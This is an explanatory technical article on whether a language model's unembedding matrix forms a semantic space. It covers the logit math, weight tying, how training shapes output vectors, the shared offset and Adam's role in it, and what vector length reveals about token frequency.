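# The geometry of the unembedding matrix in language models, and whether it forms a semantic space

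## What the unembedding matrix is, and what would make it a semantic space

The unembedding matrix is the last weight matrix of a language model. It has one row for every token in the model's vocabulary (a token is a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or another short string), and the model uses these rows to score every candidate for the next token. The matrix is called lm_head in code and the output embedding in many papers. Each row is a vector of a thousand or more numbers, much like the word vectors that computational linguists used to measure similarity in meaning before today's chatbots existed. So researchers compare the rows with each other, find related words close together, and describe the rows as a semantic space, in which distance represents difference in meaning. Whether that description is right depends on what the rows do when the model makes a prediction, and on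 what criteria an arrangement of vectors must meet to count as semantic.

### From text to probabilities

A decoder-only language model, such as GPT, Llama or Gemma, produces text one token at a time. A tokeniser first splits the text so far into tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its input embedding, and sends these vectors through a stack of layers that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The output at the last position is one vector for the whole context.

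The model then normalises that vector to produce the hidden state, h. The three models examined in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The division removes the vector's original length, so only its direction affects which token the model selects.

Every token y has its own row in the unembedding matrix, its output vector w_y. The model multiplies the entries of h by the matching entries of w_y and adds up the products. This dot product, h·w_y, is the token's logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

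p(y|x) = exp(h·w_y) / Σ_y′ exp(h·w_y′)

Here x is the context, and the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. Only differences between logits matter, because the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is exp(h·w_a − h·w_b), and a constant added to both logits cancels. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (Press and Wolf, 2016) gives the same formula for the recurrent networks that preceded transformers. Some models also transform the logits before softmax. In Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024), each logit becomes 30·tanh(logit/30), which keeps it between −30 and 30 without changing the tokens' ranking.

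A two-dimensional example shows what makes a token's dot product with the hidden state large. Suppose the hidden state is h = (2, 1) and the vocabulary has three tokens.

| Token | Output vector | Length | Logit | Cosine with h | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 35.5% |
| dog | (1, 0.8) | 1.28 | 2.8 | 0.98 | 29.0% |
| the | (2, −1) | 2.24 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 35.5% |

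Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It measures the angle between them, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The logit equals the length of h times the length of w_y times this cosine. Ranking the three tokens by angle alone would put "dog" first, because its vector points closest to the hidden state, but the model gives "dog" the lowest probability. The vector for "the" lies 53 degrees away from h, but "the" still ties with "cat" because its vector is longer.

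### Real sizes, and tied weights

Real matrices are much larger than this one, and they have far more rows than columns.

| Model | Rows (tokens) | Columns (width) | Weights in the matrix | Shared with the input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 201,088 | 2,880 | 579 million | No |
| Gemma-2-2B | 256,000 | 2,304 | 590 million | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 151,936 | 1,536 | 233 million | Yes |

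The row and column counts are Miyashita's. The row counts do not always match the developers' vocabulary figures. Google DeepMind lists 256,128 entries for Gemma 2, and the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 151,643 regular tokens, 293 fewer than the matrix has rows. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) note in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* that such row counts include reserved and padded entries. A "dictionary" of all the rows therefore contains some that do not represent ordinary text.

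The matrices have also grown, in the Llama family from 32,000 rows in Llama 2 to 128,256 in Llama 3 and 202,048 in Llama 4 (Kadav et al.). Each added row means more computation, because the model multiplies the hidden state by every row of the unembedding matrix each time it produces a token, whereas it reads only the rows of the input embedding matrix for tokens in the text. The number of rows also constrains the geometry, because vectors can all be at right angles to one another only if the space has at least as many dimensions as there are vectors (Guha, 2026, *Representational Capacity*). With 201,088 vectors in 2,880 dimensions, some pairs cannot be at right angles, whatever their tokens mean.

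The last column of the table concerns tied weights. A token needs one vector on its way into the model and another on its way out. Some developers store these in two matrices, and others tie the weights, using one matrix for both. Press and Wolf recommended tying after it improved the predictions of their recurrent networks and cut the number of parameters. The saving still appeals to makers of small models. In Gemma-2-2B, the shared matrix accounts for more than a fifth of all weights. Larger models more often keep two matrices. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, cite Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 as examples, along with the Qwen3 family, which ties weights in models of up to 4 billion parameters and unties them from 8 billion. GPT-OSS also has two matrices. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 1.16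 billion parameters for embedding and unembedding together, which matches two matrices of 201,088 by 2,880.

Many studies of "LLM embeddings" measure the input matrix. Lopardo and colleagues compared each token's input and unembedding vectors in an untied version of OLMo-1B, an open research model, and found an average cosine of 0.012, which means almost no relation. The two matrices may use different coordinate systems, so the researchers also fitted the best linear map from one to the other, but the average rose only to 0.574. A list of a token's neighbours in an untied input matrix is therefore weak evidence about the same model's unembedding matrix.

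Tied matrices are better evidence about the unembedding matrix. When Lopardo and colleagues mapped the matrices of the untied OLMo-1B onto that of a tied training run, the output vectors matched the tied vectors at 0.719 and the input embeddings at 0.525. The two runs used different versions of the training data, but this affected both comparisons. Although a tied matrix is closer to the output vectors, it is not a copy of an untied unembedding matrix. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports that tying altered the geometry of the unembedding matrix more than other design choices did, and that cosines between tokens were lower in tied matrices than in untied ones. Guha measured input embeddings across dozens of models and found the opposite pattern. Cosines averaged near zero in most untied models, while nearly all the models with clearly positive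 averages had tied weights. The two results are compatible if the vectors in a tied matrix are more spread out than an untied model's output vectors but less spread out than its input vectors.

### The comparison a model makes and the one an analyst makes

During a prediction, the model compares one hidden state with all the output vectors. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) stress in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* that this is the only comparison of representations the model performs, apart from the dot products inside the attention layers, which cover only tokens already in the text. To find the nearest neighbours of "cat", an analyst computes the cosine between its output vector and those of "dog", "the" and everything else in the vocabulary, a comparison the model never makes.

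In the toy vocabulary, the analyst's comparison gives a cosine of 0.99 between "cat" and "dog" and 0.32 between "cat" and "the". The probabilities in a single context can differ from this pattern, as they did earlier, when "cat" and "the" were equally probable and "dog" was less probable. If the hidden state changes to (1, 2), which has the same length as before, the logits become 3 for "cat", 2.6 for "dog" and 0 for "the". The probabilities are then about 58%, 39% and 3%, so "dog" is much closer to "cat" than "the" is.

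The two comparisons are linked through the difference between output vectors. The gap between two tokens' logits is h·(w_a − w_b), where h is the hidden state and w_a and w_b are the tokens' output vectors. If those vectors are nearly the same, no hidden state of ordinary length can make the logits differ by much, so the model will give the two tokens similar probabilities in every context.

Miyashita makes the stronger claim that the cosine between two output vectors "directly reflects" how far the model treats the tokens as interchangeable in context. The logit formula does not support this, because it uses the cosine between a token's vector and the hidden state, and the cosine between two tokens' vectors leaves out their lengths. For example, a fourth token with the output vector (2, 2) would have a cosine of exactly 1 with "cat". But with h = (2, 1), its logit would be 6 and that of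 "cat" would be 3, so the model would choose it about twenty times as often. Two matrices can also produce identical probabilities in every context and still have different cosines between their rows. Nielsen and colleagues found that comparing tokens with each other also has a practical problem, junk neighbours, which are vectors that are close to a great many others for no meaningful reason.

### Why researchers expect to find meaning there

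The expectation predates large language models and rests on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words which occur in similar contexts have similar meanings. "Cat" and "dog" both occur after "feed the" and before "slept", so a system that records only such facts will group them together without any definition of an animal.

Word2vec, a program that learns a vector for each word from the words around it, made the idea famous. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) described vectors in which "France" lay near "Italy" and other countries. The vector for "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" was closest to "Queen", as measured by cosine. On the paper's own set of analogy questions, one version with 640 dimensions got only 55% of the semantic questions and 59% of the grammatical ones right, counting only exact matches.

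Word2vec closely resembles the last step of a language model. In the basic form described by Goldberg and Levy in *word2vec Explained* (2014), each word has one vector as a word and another as a context for other words, and the probability of a context c given a word w is a softmax over the dot products v_c·v_w. The word vector corresponds to a language model's hidden state, and the context vectors correspond to its output vectors. Here too, training compares words with contexts, while users compare words with words. Goldberg and Levy wrote that they "don't really know" why this produces good word vectors. Their intuition, which they called "very hand-wavy", was that words sharing many contexts get pulled towards the same context vectors and so end up alike. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a firmer answer, summarising a result by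 Karkada and colleagues that such programs learn the dominant patterns in a table of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict.

The analogy with word2vec is imperfect, however, because its users normally keep the word vectors and discard the context vectors, so the practice of interpreting vectors as meanings developed around the input side. Press and Wolf argued that output vectors can capture meaning too. If two words are interchangeable, a good model should give them similar scores in the same context, and similar output vectors are an easy way to achieve that. Training produces this similarity by adjusting each output vector according to the contexts in which its token does and does not occur.

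*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) points out two practical advantages of studying these matrices. Each vector belongs to one token, which makes directions easier to interpret than those in the middle of the network. The weights are also fixed, so a relation between two rows does not depend on any particular input text.

Yet interchangeability is not the same as similarity of meaning. "Hot" and "cold" fit the same gaps in a sentence but have opposite meanings. "Die" and "death" are close in meaning but rarely fit the same gap. Capitalized "Cat" means the same as "cat" but appears mostly at the start of a sentence or in a title. A matrix that was perfect for prediction could therefore group words more by grammar, spelling or topic than by meaning.

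### Four tests of a semantic space

Calling the unembedding matrix a semantic space requires more evidence than a few appealing neighbours. Researchers can use four tests to check separate parts of the claim.

The neighbour test checks whether the output vectors closest to a token's own belong to tokens related to it in meaning. The main risk is mistaking spelling variants for evidence of a semantic space. Among input embeddings, Guha found tight clusters of forms such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats", with weaker ties between "cat" and "dog". A neighbour list made up of capitalised and plural forms shows only that the matrix groups variants of one word, not that it arranges different words by meaning.

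The rating test uses pairs of words that people have scored for how strongly they are related. Researchers compute the distance between the two vectors in each pair, then check whether ordering the pairs from closest to most distant matches ordering them from most to least related. They usually measure agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Press and Wolf applied the test to five such collections, using cosine. Because the test covers the whole range from close to distant pairs, a few striking neighbours are not enough to produce a high score. Its weakness is that it uses human judgement as the standard, so it could miss a model that organises words usefully in some other way.

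The direction test asks whether directions in the space correspond to concepts, such as the step from male to female or from singular to plural, and whether they do so better than random directions. The comparison with random directions is essential because every direction has some tokens that score highest along it, and a reader who looks at twenty of them will often find a theme. Analogies need a similar comparison. When Guha repeated the "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" sum with a language model's input embeddings, leaving out tokens that contained the query words, "queen" was among the forty nearest tokens but did not come first. Interpreting this result requires knowing how often "queen" appears when an arbitrary difference is added to "king" instead.

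The last test, the behaviour test, is whether distances between output vectors predict something about what the model does, such as which tokens rise and fall together in probability across many contexts. A matrix could pass the other three tests and fail this one. An analyst could then read word meaning from its geometry but learn little about the model's predictions. The model never computes a distance between two tokens, so the matrix cannot pass this test by definition. The evidence has to come from contexts that were not used to choose the distance measure.

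## How training positions the output vectors

A model's output vectors start as random numbers, so any structure among them comes from training. The model reads a large body of text and predicts the next token at every position. An optimiser then changes the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The formula for this change shows which tokens can end up with similar output vectors.

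### The pull and the push on one vector

The loss at one position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, y. Written out with the softmax formula, it is

L = −h·w_y + log Σ_v exp(h·w_v)

The gradient for an output vector w_v is the direction in which a change to w_v would raise the loss fastest. Differentiating gives (p(v) − 1)h if v was the correct token and p(v)h if it was not. Over many positions the contributions add up:

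gradient for w_v = Σ_i (p_i(v) − [v = y_i]) h_i

Here i runs over the positions in the text, and the square bracket is 1 when v was the correct token and 0 otherwise. The optimiser moves w_v a small step against the gradient. Each occurrence of v therefore pulls w_v towards the hidden state of the context before it, most strongly where the model gave v a low probability. Where a different token came next, the step pushes w_v away from the hidden state, in proportion to the probability the model gave v.

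In the toy vocabulary of "cat", "dog" and "the", the hidden state (2, 1) gave probabilities of 35.5%, 29.0% and 35.5%. Suppose "dog" comes next and the step size is 0.1. The training step adds 0.1 × 0.71 × (2, 1) to the vector for "dog", moving it from (1, 0.8) to about (1.14, 0.87), and subtracts 0.1 × 0.355 × (2, 1) from each of the other two vectors. The same hidden state now gives "dog" a probability of 41% and the others 29.5% each.

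A token's output vector receives a gradient at every position because softmax gives every token some probability, but its input embedding receives one only when the token is in the text the model is reading. If a token never occurs in the training text, its input embedding stays close to its random starting point, while its output vector keeps moving away from the hidden states of other tokens' contexts.

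### Why tokens with the same contexts converge

Suppose that two tokens, a and b, are equally likely to come next in every context, and let g = w_a − w_b be the gap between their output vectors. On average, their occurrences pull both vectors equally, so the pulls cancel in the gap and only the pushes remain:

average change in g = −η Σ_x π(x) (p(a|x) − p(b|x)) h_x

Here η is the step size, π(x) is the frequency of context x, and h_x is its hidden state. The ratio of the two probabilities is exp(h_x·g). If h_x·g is positive, the model gives a the higher probability, although a is not the more frequent token in the text, and the step subtracts a multiple of h_x from the gap. If h_x·g is negative, the step adds a multiple of h_x. Either way, the context shrinks the part of the gap that lies along h_x. With small steps, the two vectors converge in every direction that the hidden states span.

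Bertolotti and Cazzola (2024) prove in *By Tying Embeddings You Are Assuming the Distributional Hypothesis* that if a model predicts perfectly, two tokens that are equally likely in every context must have identical output vectors. The proof requires the model to have as many linearly independent hidden states as dimensions. The difference between the two output vectors has a dot product of zero with each of those hidden states, so it must be zero.

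Two real tokens are rarely equally likely in every context. If b is half as likely as a in every context, h·g must equal log 2, about 0.69, for every hidden state h, so the gap g cannot be zero. This is true even though the two tokens are distributed across contexts in the same way, so differences in frequency also affect the geometry.

### What comes before a token and what comes after it

The words "a" and "an" follow much the same text, but "a" comes before consonant sounds and "an" before vowel sounds. Their output vectors should therefore be similar and their input embeddings less so. "Am" and "are" follow different subjects but come before similar words, so their input embeddings should be more similar than their output vectors.

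In *Probability Signature*, Yao and Xu (2025) use this contrast to predict how the vectors move early in training, when they approximate the hidden state by the input embedding of the latest token. Under this approximation, each output vector moves towards an average of the input embeddings of the tokens that directly precede its own token in the corpus, and each input embedding moves towards an average of the output vectors of the tokens that directly follow its own. Yao and Xu call these distributions of preceding and following tokens probability signatures.

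They first tested the idea on arithmetic, with a small linear model that had to add three numbers and give an answer between 101 and 140, wrapping round to 101 after 140. Neighbouring answers share most of their possible inputs, and the output vectors for the answers formed a ring. The ring came from this overlap and did not show that the model could do the sums, since it never learned to do this kind of addition well.

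Yao and Xu then trained models with the Qwen2.5 architecture on parts of the Pile, a large open text corpus. They found that the cosines between output vectors correlated with the cosines between the tokens' preceding-token distributions. The cosines between input embeddings correlated with those between following-token distributions, and the match was closest among highly similar pairs. In the released Qwen2.5-3B, which has tied weights, the sum of the two distributions reproduced the main blocks of similar tokens and the numerical order of the digits 0 to 9. They warn that this estimate may fail for other released models because it depends on the initial weights and the actual training data.

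The theory also leaves out attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. In a trained model, the hidden state represents much more than the last token, so two output vectors can become similar because their tokens suit the same topics, even when the words directly before them differ.

### Partial overlap across a whole vocabulary

Most pairs of words share some contexts and not others. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) work out how training arranges the output vectors of such words in a simplified model. They replace the network with one vector for each distinct context, which training can place anywhere. They also assume that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, and they penalise long vectors, with the penalty shrinking towards zero.

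Under these assumptions, the directions of the vectors depend on a table with one row per word and one column per context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context in the training data and 0 if it never does. Subtracting each column's average gives the centred matrix. (Strictly, this matrix stands in for the one in the theorem. The match is proved in symmetric cases and supported by experiments in others.)

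A small example has four words and twelve contexts. Four contexts, such as "she fed the", allow either animal, four such as "she watered the" allow either plant, and each word has one context that allows nothing else. The centred matrix is then:

| Word | 4 animal contexts | 4 plant contexts | Cat only | Dog only | Rose only | Tulip only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
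| dog | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| rose | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| tulip | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

Singular value decomposition splits such a matrix into components. Each component pairs a pattern over words with a pattern over contexts, and its singular value measures its size. Here the largest component, with a singular value of 3, separates animals from plants. Two smaller ones, each with a singular value of 1, separate "cat" from "dog" and "rose" from "tulip". A word's coordinates in the output matrix are its entries in these patterns, each multiplied by the square root of the singular value. Apart from a rotation and an overall scale, this gives:

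- cat: (0.87, 0.71, 0)
- dog: (0.87, −0.71, 0)
- rose: (−0.87, 0, 0.71)
- tulip: (−0.87, 0, −0.71)

The cosine between "cat" and "dog" is 0.2, and the cosine between "cat" and "rose" is −0.6. This division between animals and plants comes entirely from which words can follow which contexts, since the table doesn't label any word as an animal or a plant.

Large components also appear first. Zhao and Thrampoulidis show that the time a component takes to appear is inversely proportional to its singular value, so the model would separate animals from plants in a third of the time it needs to separate "cat" from "dog". Their proof uses squared error instead of the usual loss, but their experiments with the usual loss gave the same order. A two-layer transformer trained on sentences about organisms distinguished animals from plants by pass 20 through the data, and learned finer categories such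 as "lives in water" between passes 40 and 200.

The results were less clear for natural text. Zhao and Thrampoulidis built the matrix for 1,000 words and 10,000 short contexts, once from simple children's stories and once from Wikipedia. Single components usually made no sense to a human reader. When they grouped words by the signs of their entries in the top five to seven components, they found groups of past-tense verbs, prepositions, proper names, months and numbers. Most of the groups were grammatical, and they attributed this to the small sample and the simple contexts.

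Zhao and Thrampoulidis also found readable groups in GPT-2's output matrix. Building the full table for GPT-2's training text would have taken too much computation, so they took the components from the output matrix itself. They therefore did not test whether the groups arose from factorising that table. They conjecture that a real model, which has far fewer dimensions than tokens, keeps only the largest components, and so far a small synthetic test supports this.

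The same reasoning can explain why differences between word vectors line up. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, treat each token as a combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal and male. Suppose that, in contexts which leave gender open, the odds of "king" against "queen" equal the odds of "man" against "woman". The logarithm of the odds is h·(w_king − w_queen) for one pair and h·(w_man − w_woman) for the other, so the two differences must agree in every direction those contexts cover. Jiang and colleagues also show, for a simplified loss with fixed context vectors, that gradient descent makes the differences parallel even without equal odds.

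### Circles of months and lines of years

Some statistics of language are regular enough to predict a geometric shape. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada and colleagues observe that how often two months occur near each other, relative to chance, depends mainly on the time between them. March and April, for example, have about the same value as August and September. Because the calendar also wraps around from December to January, the main components of a table of these values are waves. The two largest are a sine and a cosine that complete one cycle per year. Plotting each month by its values on those two waves puts the twelve months on a circle in calendar order.

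Years do not wrap round, so the same mathematics gives an open curve. Smaller components with faster waves add ripples to it.

The circle does not depend on sentences that mention two months together. When Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from their Wikipedia statistics, the months still formed a circle in 1,000-dimensional word vectors. They left out "May" because it is also a verb. Each month's co-occurrences with seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" were enough to recover its position. Co-occurrences with the numbers from "one" to "seventeen", which are not seasonal, were not enough.

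Karkada and colleagues prove their results for word-embedding models similar to word2vec. Their evidence from large language models comes from internal representations, not the unembedding matrix. It is reasonable to predict that the output vectors for months also form a circle, because months follow seasonal contexts too, but these experiments do not confirm it.

### The puzzle of contexts that occur only once

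These accounts rely on different words following the same context. But a passage of several hundred tokens almost never occurs twice in a training corpus, so its training target is usually a single next token, called a one-hot label. In the four-word example, removing the eight shared contexts leaves each word with one context of its own. All the singular values then equal 1, and every pair of words has a cosine of −1/3, so "cat" is as far from "dog" as it is from "tulip".

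This arrangement, known as neural collapse, appears when a sufficiently flexible network trains for a very long time on equally common classes with one correct label per example. Each class's output vector ends up equally far from all the others, regardless of what the classes mean. If language models train mostly on one-hot labels, why do they learn that some words are related?

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, give an answer based on timing. They trained small transformers on three artificial languages in which every context had only one correct continuation. In the simplest language, each input contained a unique number, a shade (such as dark red) and a shape variant (such as small circle). The correct label for that example was a single token for "red circle". The labels did not indicate that "red circle" had more in common with "red square"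 than with "blue star".

Early in training, the hidden states grouped contexts by shared colour and shape. In some models, their correlation with the intended pattern of similarities was close to 1. After thousands more passes through the data, this structure faded and the hidden states moved towards being equally far apart. Models went through the same stages on a language with subjects, verbs and objects and on another with nested phrases, although the narrowest models kept more of the early structure in the nested language.

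This order arises because contexts that share tokens start with related hidden states, and separating them takes further training. Zhao and colleagues reproduced the order in a model without attention that adds up its input vectors and rescales the sum to a fixed length. They proved that, under certain starting conditions, the model's first training step favours grouping by shared attributes, and that its best possible final state is equal separation.

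They measured hidden states, not output vectors. But the gradient formula connects the two, because each output vector accumulates the hidden states of the contexts before its token. If the contexts for two tokens have similar hidden states, training pulls the tokens' output vectors in similar directions, even if the tokens never follow the same context.

There are also reasons to doubt that large language models ever reach the collapsed state. The experiments repeated the same data up to 10,000 times, whereas language models mostly train on fresh text. Separating all the tokens in a vocabulary exactly equally would also require almost as many dimensions as tokens, far more than real models have. And contexts a few tokens long recur with different continuations, though Zhao and colleagues leave open how much these contexts contribute.

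### What tying the weights changes

Bertolotti and Cazzola argue that the two roles of a tied vector call for different kinds of similarity. Two tokens should have similar input embeddings if replacing one with the other leaves the predictions for the rest of the text unchanged. They should have similar output vectors if they are equally probable in the same contexts. Tying suits data in which pairs of tokens that meet one condition also meet the other, unlike "am" and "are".

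Bertolotti and Cazzola tested this with a small model that filled in missing binary digits. Two symbols stood for 1 and were interchangeable in every way. Two others stood for 0 and had the same effect on the rest of the string, but one appeared nine times as often as the other. In the untied model, the input embeddings converged for both pairs, while the output vectors converged only for the two 1 symbols. In the tied model, the vectors for the two 0 symbols came under opposing pressures, and the distance between them varied widely between runs. The tied model was also slightly less accurate than the untied one.

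When a language model uses the same matrix for input and output embeddings, the output role tends to shape it more. Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch and found that the output side contributed about 70% of the matrix's total gradient during the first 1,000 steps. The output vectors also changed more in the untied version. After 20,000 steps, their average cosine with their starting positions was 0.56, compared with 0.87 for the input embeddings.

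Lopardo and colleagues tested whether this imbalance makes a tied matrix resemble an output matrix by multiplying the input-side gradients by five in another training run. After 10,000 steps, the match with an untied output matrix was 0.369 rather than 0.384, and the match with an untied input matrix was 0.222 rather than 0.216. Both changes were in the predicted direction but small, and each setting had only one run. The resemblance itself is better established, since it also appears when the tied GPT-Neo-2.7B is compared with the untied Pythia-2.8B (0.637 for the output matrix and 0.507 for the input matrix).

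### Similarity of use

Training can therefore make output vectors similar when their tokens follow similar contexts. The distributional hypothesis holds that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, but much besides meaning determines where a word can occur. *From Frequency to Meaning* (Turney and Pantel, 2010) traces the hypothesis to work by the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth in the 1950s.

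Grammar is the most obvious influence. After "she has already", a past participle is likely whatever its meaning, so that context pulls on the vectors for "eaten", "left" and "paid". Register also matters, because "kids" and "offspring" can refer to the same children, but "kids" follows casual conversation and "offspring" scientific prose. The vector for a word ending such as "ization" depends on the word stems that come before it.

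A difference in language or script can also separate the output vectors of words with the same meaning. The English "dog" and the German "Hund" rarely follow the same text, so their vectors would be far apart if only shared contexts mattered. The vectors can be closer if the layers below produce similar hidden states for English and German sentences about dogs. Even then, the hidden states must differ enough for the model to choose the right language, and that difference pushes the vectors apart.

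## The shared offset, vector length and token frequency

Output vectors can also look alike because they have a large component in common, whatever contexts their tokens share. This component, the shared offset, is the mean of all the rows, and it is large in many models. Cosine similarity is very sensitive to it. For example, the vectors (0, 1) and (0, −1) have a cosine of −1, but adding (10, 0) to both gives (10, 1) and (10, −1), whose cosine is 0.98. The distance between them is still 2, because both moved by the same amount. Centring, which subtracts the mean from every row, brings the cosine back to −1.

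The offset's effect depends on its length relative to that of the vectors. If all the vectors have the same length, the average cosine across a large vocabulary is the square of the ratio of the offset's length to theirs. An offset half as long as the vectors gives an average of 0.25, and one nine-tenths as long gives 0.81. Guha found clearly positive averages, nearly all in tied matrices, that typically ranged from 0.1 to 0.9.

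### Rare tokens pushed in one direction

*Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He et al., 2019) described the effect in an English-to-German translation transformer with tied weights. Almost every pair of rows had a positive cosine. In a two-dimensional plot, the rows formed a narrow cone, while word2vec vectors spread on all sides of the origin.

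Gao and colleagues explained the cone by considering a token that never occurs in training, so that training only pushes its output vector away from hidden states. If some direction has a negative dot product with every hidden state, moving the vector along it lowers the token's logit in every context, so the loss keeps falling however long the vector becomes. They proved that such a direction exists exactly when the origin lies outside the convex hull of the hidden states, the smallest convex shape that contains them all, and argued that layer normalisation makes this very likely in practice. Rare tokens are the wrong answer in almost every context, so their vectors drift in much the same direction as an absent token's and end up close together.

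To widen the cone, Gao and colleagues penalized the average cosine between rows. This lowered a language model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2.0 points on the WikiText-2 dataset and raised translation scores by about one point.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, credit Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021) with showing that the vectors appear to lie in a narrow cone mostly because they all share a single shift away from the origin. Measured from their own mean, the vectors spread almost evenly in all directions.

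### Why Adam lets the mean drift

The pushes on rare tokens do not explain the shift by themselves. With y as the correct token, the gradients at one position in the text add up to zero over the vocabulary:

Σ_v (p(v) − [v = y]) h = (1 − 1) h = 0

The pull on the correct token therefore equals the combined push on the other tokens. Plain gradient descent multiplies every gradient by the same step size, so the changes to the output vectors also add up to zero, and the mean of the vectors stays where it started. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk show that this remains true with momentum, which averages gradients over recent steps.

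Most developers train language models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that this running average is roughly proportional to a token's frequency (a straight line accounted for 85% of the variation on average). A token 100 times rarer than another therefore gets steps about ten times larger for the same gradient.

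Suppose a training step would pull one frequent token 1 unit along h and push 100 rare tokens back by 0.01 units each, so that the movements sum to zero. If Adam makes the rare tokens' steps ten times larger, the pushes total 10 units against a pull of 1, and the mean of the 101 vectors moves about 0.09 units away from h. Adam also enlarges the pull on a rare token when it occurs, but an untrained model gives rare tokens far more probability than their frequency warrants, so the pushes on them initially outweigh the pulls.

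To test this account, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk changed Adam so that all tokens shared one average value for the squared gradients. They called the result Coupled Adam, applied it only to the embedding matrix, and trained matching pairs of models with tied weights.

| Model and training data | Optimiser | Offset as a share of average vector length | Correlation with human word ratings | Correlation of length with frequency |
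|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M parameters, 20B tokens | Adam | 82% | 0.05 | −0.66 |
| | Coupled Adam | 3% | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| 760M parameters, 20B tokens | Adam | 73% | 0.03 | −0.64 |
| | Coupled Adam | 1% | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| 2.6B parameters, 210B tokens | Adam | 41% | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| | Coupled Adam | 14% | 0.67 | 0.69 |

With standard Adam, the offset in the 125M model grew from 67% of the average vector length after 5 billion training tokens to 82% after 20 billion. Plain gradient descent with momentum kept it at 1 or 2%, as the zero-sum argument predicts. Earlier, *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2021) had found that freezing the vectors of rare tokens during training reduced the problem for the whole vocabulary. This fits the Adam explanation, because those vectors receive the enlarged steps.

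The word ratings come from four collections of word pairs, and the model's score for each pair is the cosine between its two vectors. The low scores for the small Adam models show how badly an offset can distort raw cosines. But Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk did not report scores for the same matrices after centring, so the gains do not show that models trained with Coupled Adam learned more about word meaning. Coupled Adam had little effect on prediction. The 2.6B model had a slightly worse loss with Coupled Adam when trained on 52 billion tokens (2.273 against 2.257) and a slightly better one when trained on 210 billion (2.129 against 2.131). Each of these larger models had only one training run.

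Coupled Adam also left an offset of 14% in the largest model. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that tied weights are the cause, since the zero-sum argument covers only the gradients from the output side, but they did not test this.

### Centring during pretraining

A developer can also remove the offset directly. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) subtracted the mean output vector from every row after each training step. In a second version, they added a small penalty on the squared length of the mean. The subtraction doesn't change the model's probabilities, so its purpose was to avoid numerical errors.

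The average logit in a context is the dot product of the hidden state with the mean output vector, so a large offset can make all the logits large. Computers store large numbers less precisely. Suppose one logit is 128.5 and ten others are 128. The leading token should have a probability of 14.2%, but rounding 128.5 to 128 lowers that to 9.1%. Errors like this can make training diverge.

Stollenwerk and colleagues trained models of 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates, with tied and untied weights. They measured how much worse the final loss was, on average, than at the best learning rate. For the untied 221M model, the figure was 0.412 without any remedy, 0.061 with subtraction, 0.056 with the penalty, and 0.073 with the logits limited by the tanh formula that Gemma 2 uses. They treat differences as small as those among the last three figures as noise.

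An offset can also develop without any influence from the input side. In their untied runs without centring, the mean output vector grew large at the higher learning rates. Two models with the same architecture and training text can therefore have very different average cosines between their output vectors only because their developers chose different optimiser settings.

### What length reveals about frequency

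If a token is 1,000 times as frequent as another with the same distribution over contexts, its logit must be higher by log 1,000, about 6.9, in every context. The model can produce this gap if all its hidden states share a component along one direction. If that component is 10, for example, the two tokens' output vectors need to differ by only 0.69 along that direction. A token's position along the direction then reflects its frequency.

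Vector length is a much less reliable measure of token frequency. Frequent tokens can have long vectors because they lie far along the shared direction, and rare tokens because they lie far in the opposite direction. The correlations in the table have opposite signs for this reason or a similar one. Rare tokens tended to have longer vectors with standard Adam, while frequent tokens did with Coupled Adam. Interpreting length as frequency or importance therefore requires knowing how the model was trained.

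Length can also reflect poor training. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) ranked GPT-2 small's tokens by how strongly their output vectors projected onto parts of the network, after centring the vectors and then dividing each by its length. Dividing by length lowered the scores of tokens that made little sense to a reader. Centring beforehand kept statistical information related to token probability, which is further evidence that an output vector's direction, as well as its length, carries information about frequency.

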